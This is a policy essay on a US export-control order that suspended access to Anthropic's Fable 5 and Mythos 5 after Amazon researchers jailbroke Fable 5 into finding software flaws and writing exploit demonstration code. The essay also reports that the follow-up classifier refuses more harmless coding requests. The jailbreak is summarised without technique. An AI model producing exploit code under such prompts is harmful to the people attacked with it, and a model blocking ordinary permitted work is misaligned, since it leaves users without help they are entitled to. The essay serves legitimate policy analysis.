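The hour-by-hour details come mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), whose source for the 90-minute deadline was at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. This applied to people living in the United States unless they were citizens or permanent residents, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce did not order the company to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

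Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown made a rule about foreigners affect every American customer. Still, a company facing penalties for each mistake had few safer options that evening. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. This might make a narrower response possible next time.

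On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter listed the permitted organisations in an annex and also restored access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic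 fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

### Why did the government act?

Both sides agree that Amazon's report set off the events of 12 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

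The two sides disagree about how serious this was and what happened next. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had shared their evidence only verbally. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company also said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

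These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic's officials told the administration that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in the safeguards. A company that believed this might well refuse to withdraw a product it had released three days earlier.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little. Officials may still have been reasonable to worry on the first night, when they had a warning from a major cloud company and little time to test it.

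Officials may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Fixing the jailbreak would not have resolved either concern.

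### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which does not seem to justify cutting off a hospital in Canada.

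More fundamentally, Anthropic may not be exporting anything when it answers a prompt. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An employee who can read a model's weights probably receives technology, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers.

The Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

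Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

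Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favourable and considers the authority plausible. He argues that an answer that helps someone build tools for cyberattacks might itself be controlled technology. That seems reasonable for a working exploit but much less so for a recipe or a contract summary, and the letter covered every use of both models.

No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

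Commerce has since issued a public rule on the related problem of remote access to advanced chips, though it does not cover access to AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule controls the chips in the data centres, so the department does not have to argue that remote use is an export.

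### What the shutdown cost defenders

Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The American organisations on Commerce's list regained it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government. According to Chatham House, the European Union received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

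There appears to be no public estimate of how many repairs this delayed. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and several could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so routine work probably suffered little. Partners working on flaws that only Mythos could find would have lost more. Attackers could still use the same weaker models as everyone else.

Some of the burden on users continued after the shutdown. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. As a result, people who use the public model to fix their own software get more refusals because of a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

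### The case for a government licence

Supporters of licensing can point out that a cut-off comes too late for anything the model has already produced. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because it stops the export first and leaves the technical argument for later. Unlike two weeks without a model, a successful attack on a power grid may cause losses that can't be recovered.

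A government may also know things that an AI company doesn't, such as who really controls a foreign partner. Unlike the company, it loses no revenue by turning a customer away. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably dangerous, provided the law protects companies against political favouritism.

How often a government used this power would depend on how it tested for danger. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two tests. A model fails an incremental-risk test if it lets adversaries do something they could not already do with other tools. Under a capability-based test, it fails simply for having a dangerous skill. Judging by Amazon's report, Fable 5 would probably have passed the first test, since weaker models could do the same work, but nearly every leading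 model might fail the second.

Hoefer takes the capability-based test seriously because nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. The test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But if a freely available model already has the capability, withdrawing access to another one protects very little and takes a tool away from defenders. The incremental test therefore seems better for most decisions, with short emergency pauses while officials investigate.

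### Leverage at home and dependence abroad

When the government issued the June order, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, and an official told Axios that other companies' models were not as capable as Mythos. Both statements may be true, but Commerce did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment.

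The executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but the government has just shown that it can take a product off the market in an afternoon, which makes it harder for other companies to refuse a voluntary process. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to defy the White House. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request, without an export order.

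Licensing also lets officials choose which companies get the best security tools. John Coleman, of the free-speech group FIRE, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the organisations it readmitted, according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. People made the same complaint about Anthropic's choices in April. But companies that Anthropic turns down can go to a rival AI company, whereas the government's list can cover every American supplier.

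Allies have even less influence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that restrictions may push other countries toward open-weight models, including Chinese ones, which anyone can download and no supplier can revoke. Cutting off access too freely may therefore reduce the number of users a government can cut off.

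Arms exporters also risk losing buyers to rivals. But an army takes years to replace its fighter jets, while a company can sometimes change AI models in a few weeks.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as when inspectors track weapons by serial number. This is a strong objection to controls on weights that people have already downloaded, but it is less convincing for a hosted model, since the June order did stop people from using Fable 5. The problem was that Anthropic could cut off access but could not tell which users should keep it.

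### Notice and appeal

Warning a partner before cutting off its access can defeat the purpose, because a dishonest partner would use the time to copy its results and delete its records. When the danger is serious, the company should cut access first and explain immediately afterward. It should identify the accounts and the rule involved, describe the evidence as far as secrecy allows, and say what the partner must do to regain access.

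An explanation also helps the side that gives it. In June, Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government to review the report and then trained a classifier to block the technique. It could have started sooner if the government had sent the evidence with the first demand.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and can rule quickly. If a detector wrongly suspends a hospital's security team during a ransomware attack, an answer next month is useless. A reviewer on call could restore access for named staff within an hour or two and have someone watch their requests until the investigation ends. An honest team should be willing to accept this monitoring, and it would keep a dishonest team under observation.

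Companies need stronger protection against government orders because they cannot switch to another government. Congress could let Commerce impose an emergency suspension without warning. The suspension would expire after 14 days unless the department gave written reasons and independent technical experts confirmed the danger. Commerce already has a centre that tests AI models, but its experts should not have the final word on their own department's order. The June controls lasted 18 days, so this limit would have shortened them by only four days. It would also have required the department to state whether its concern was a jailbreak, a Korean phone company or the department's own unprepared systems.

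The European Union's AI Act offers a partial model. RUSI notes that it gives the EU's AI Office published powers to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, whereas the American executive order relies on a secret threshold.

Partners should be able to appeal, as AI companies should, because they lose the tool and may be the ones under suspicion. SK Telecom denied the allegation in a newspaper, but it seems to have had no formal way to appeal. Officials may be unable to show their intelligence to a foreign company, but they could show it to an independent reviewer with a security clearance. The reviewer could still reach the wrong answer, but someone other than the accuser would have examined the evidence.
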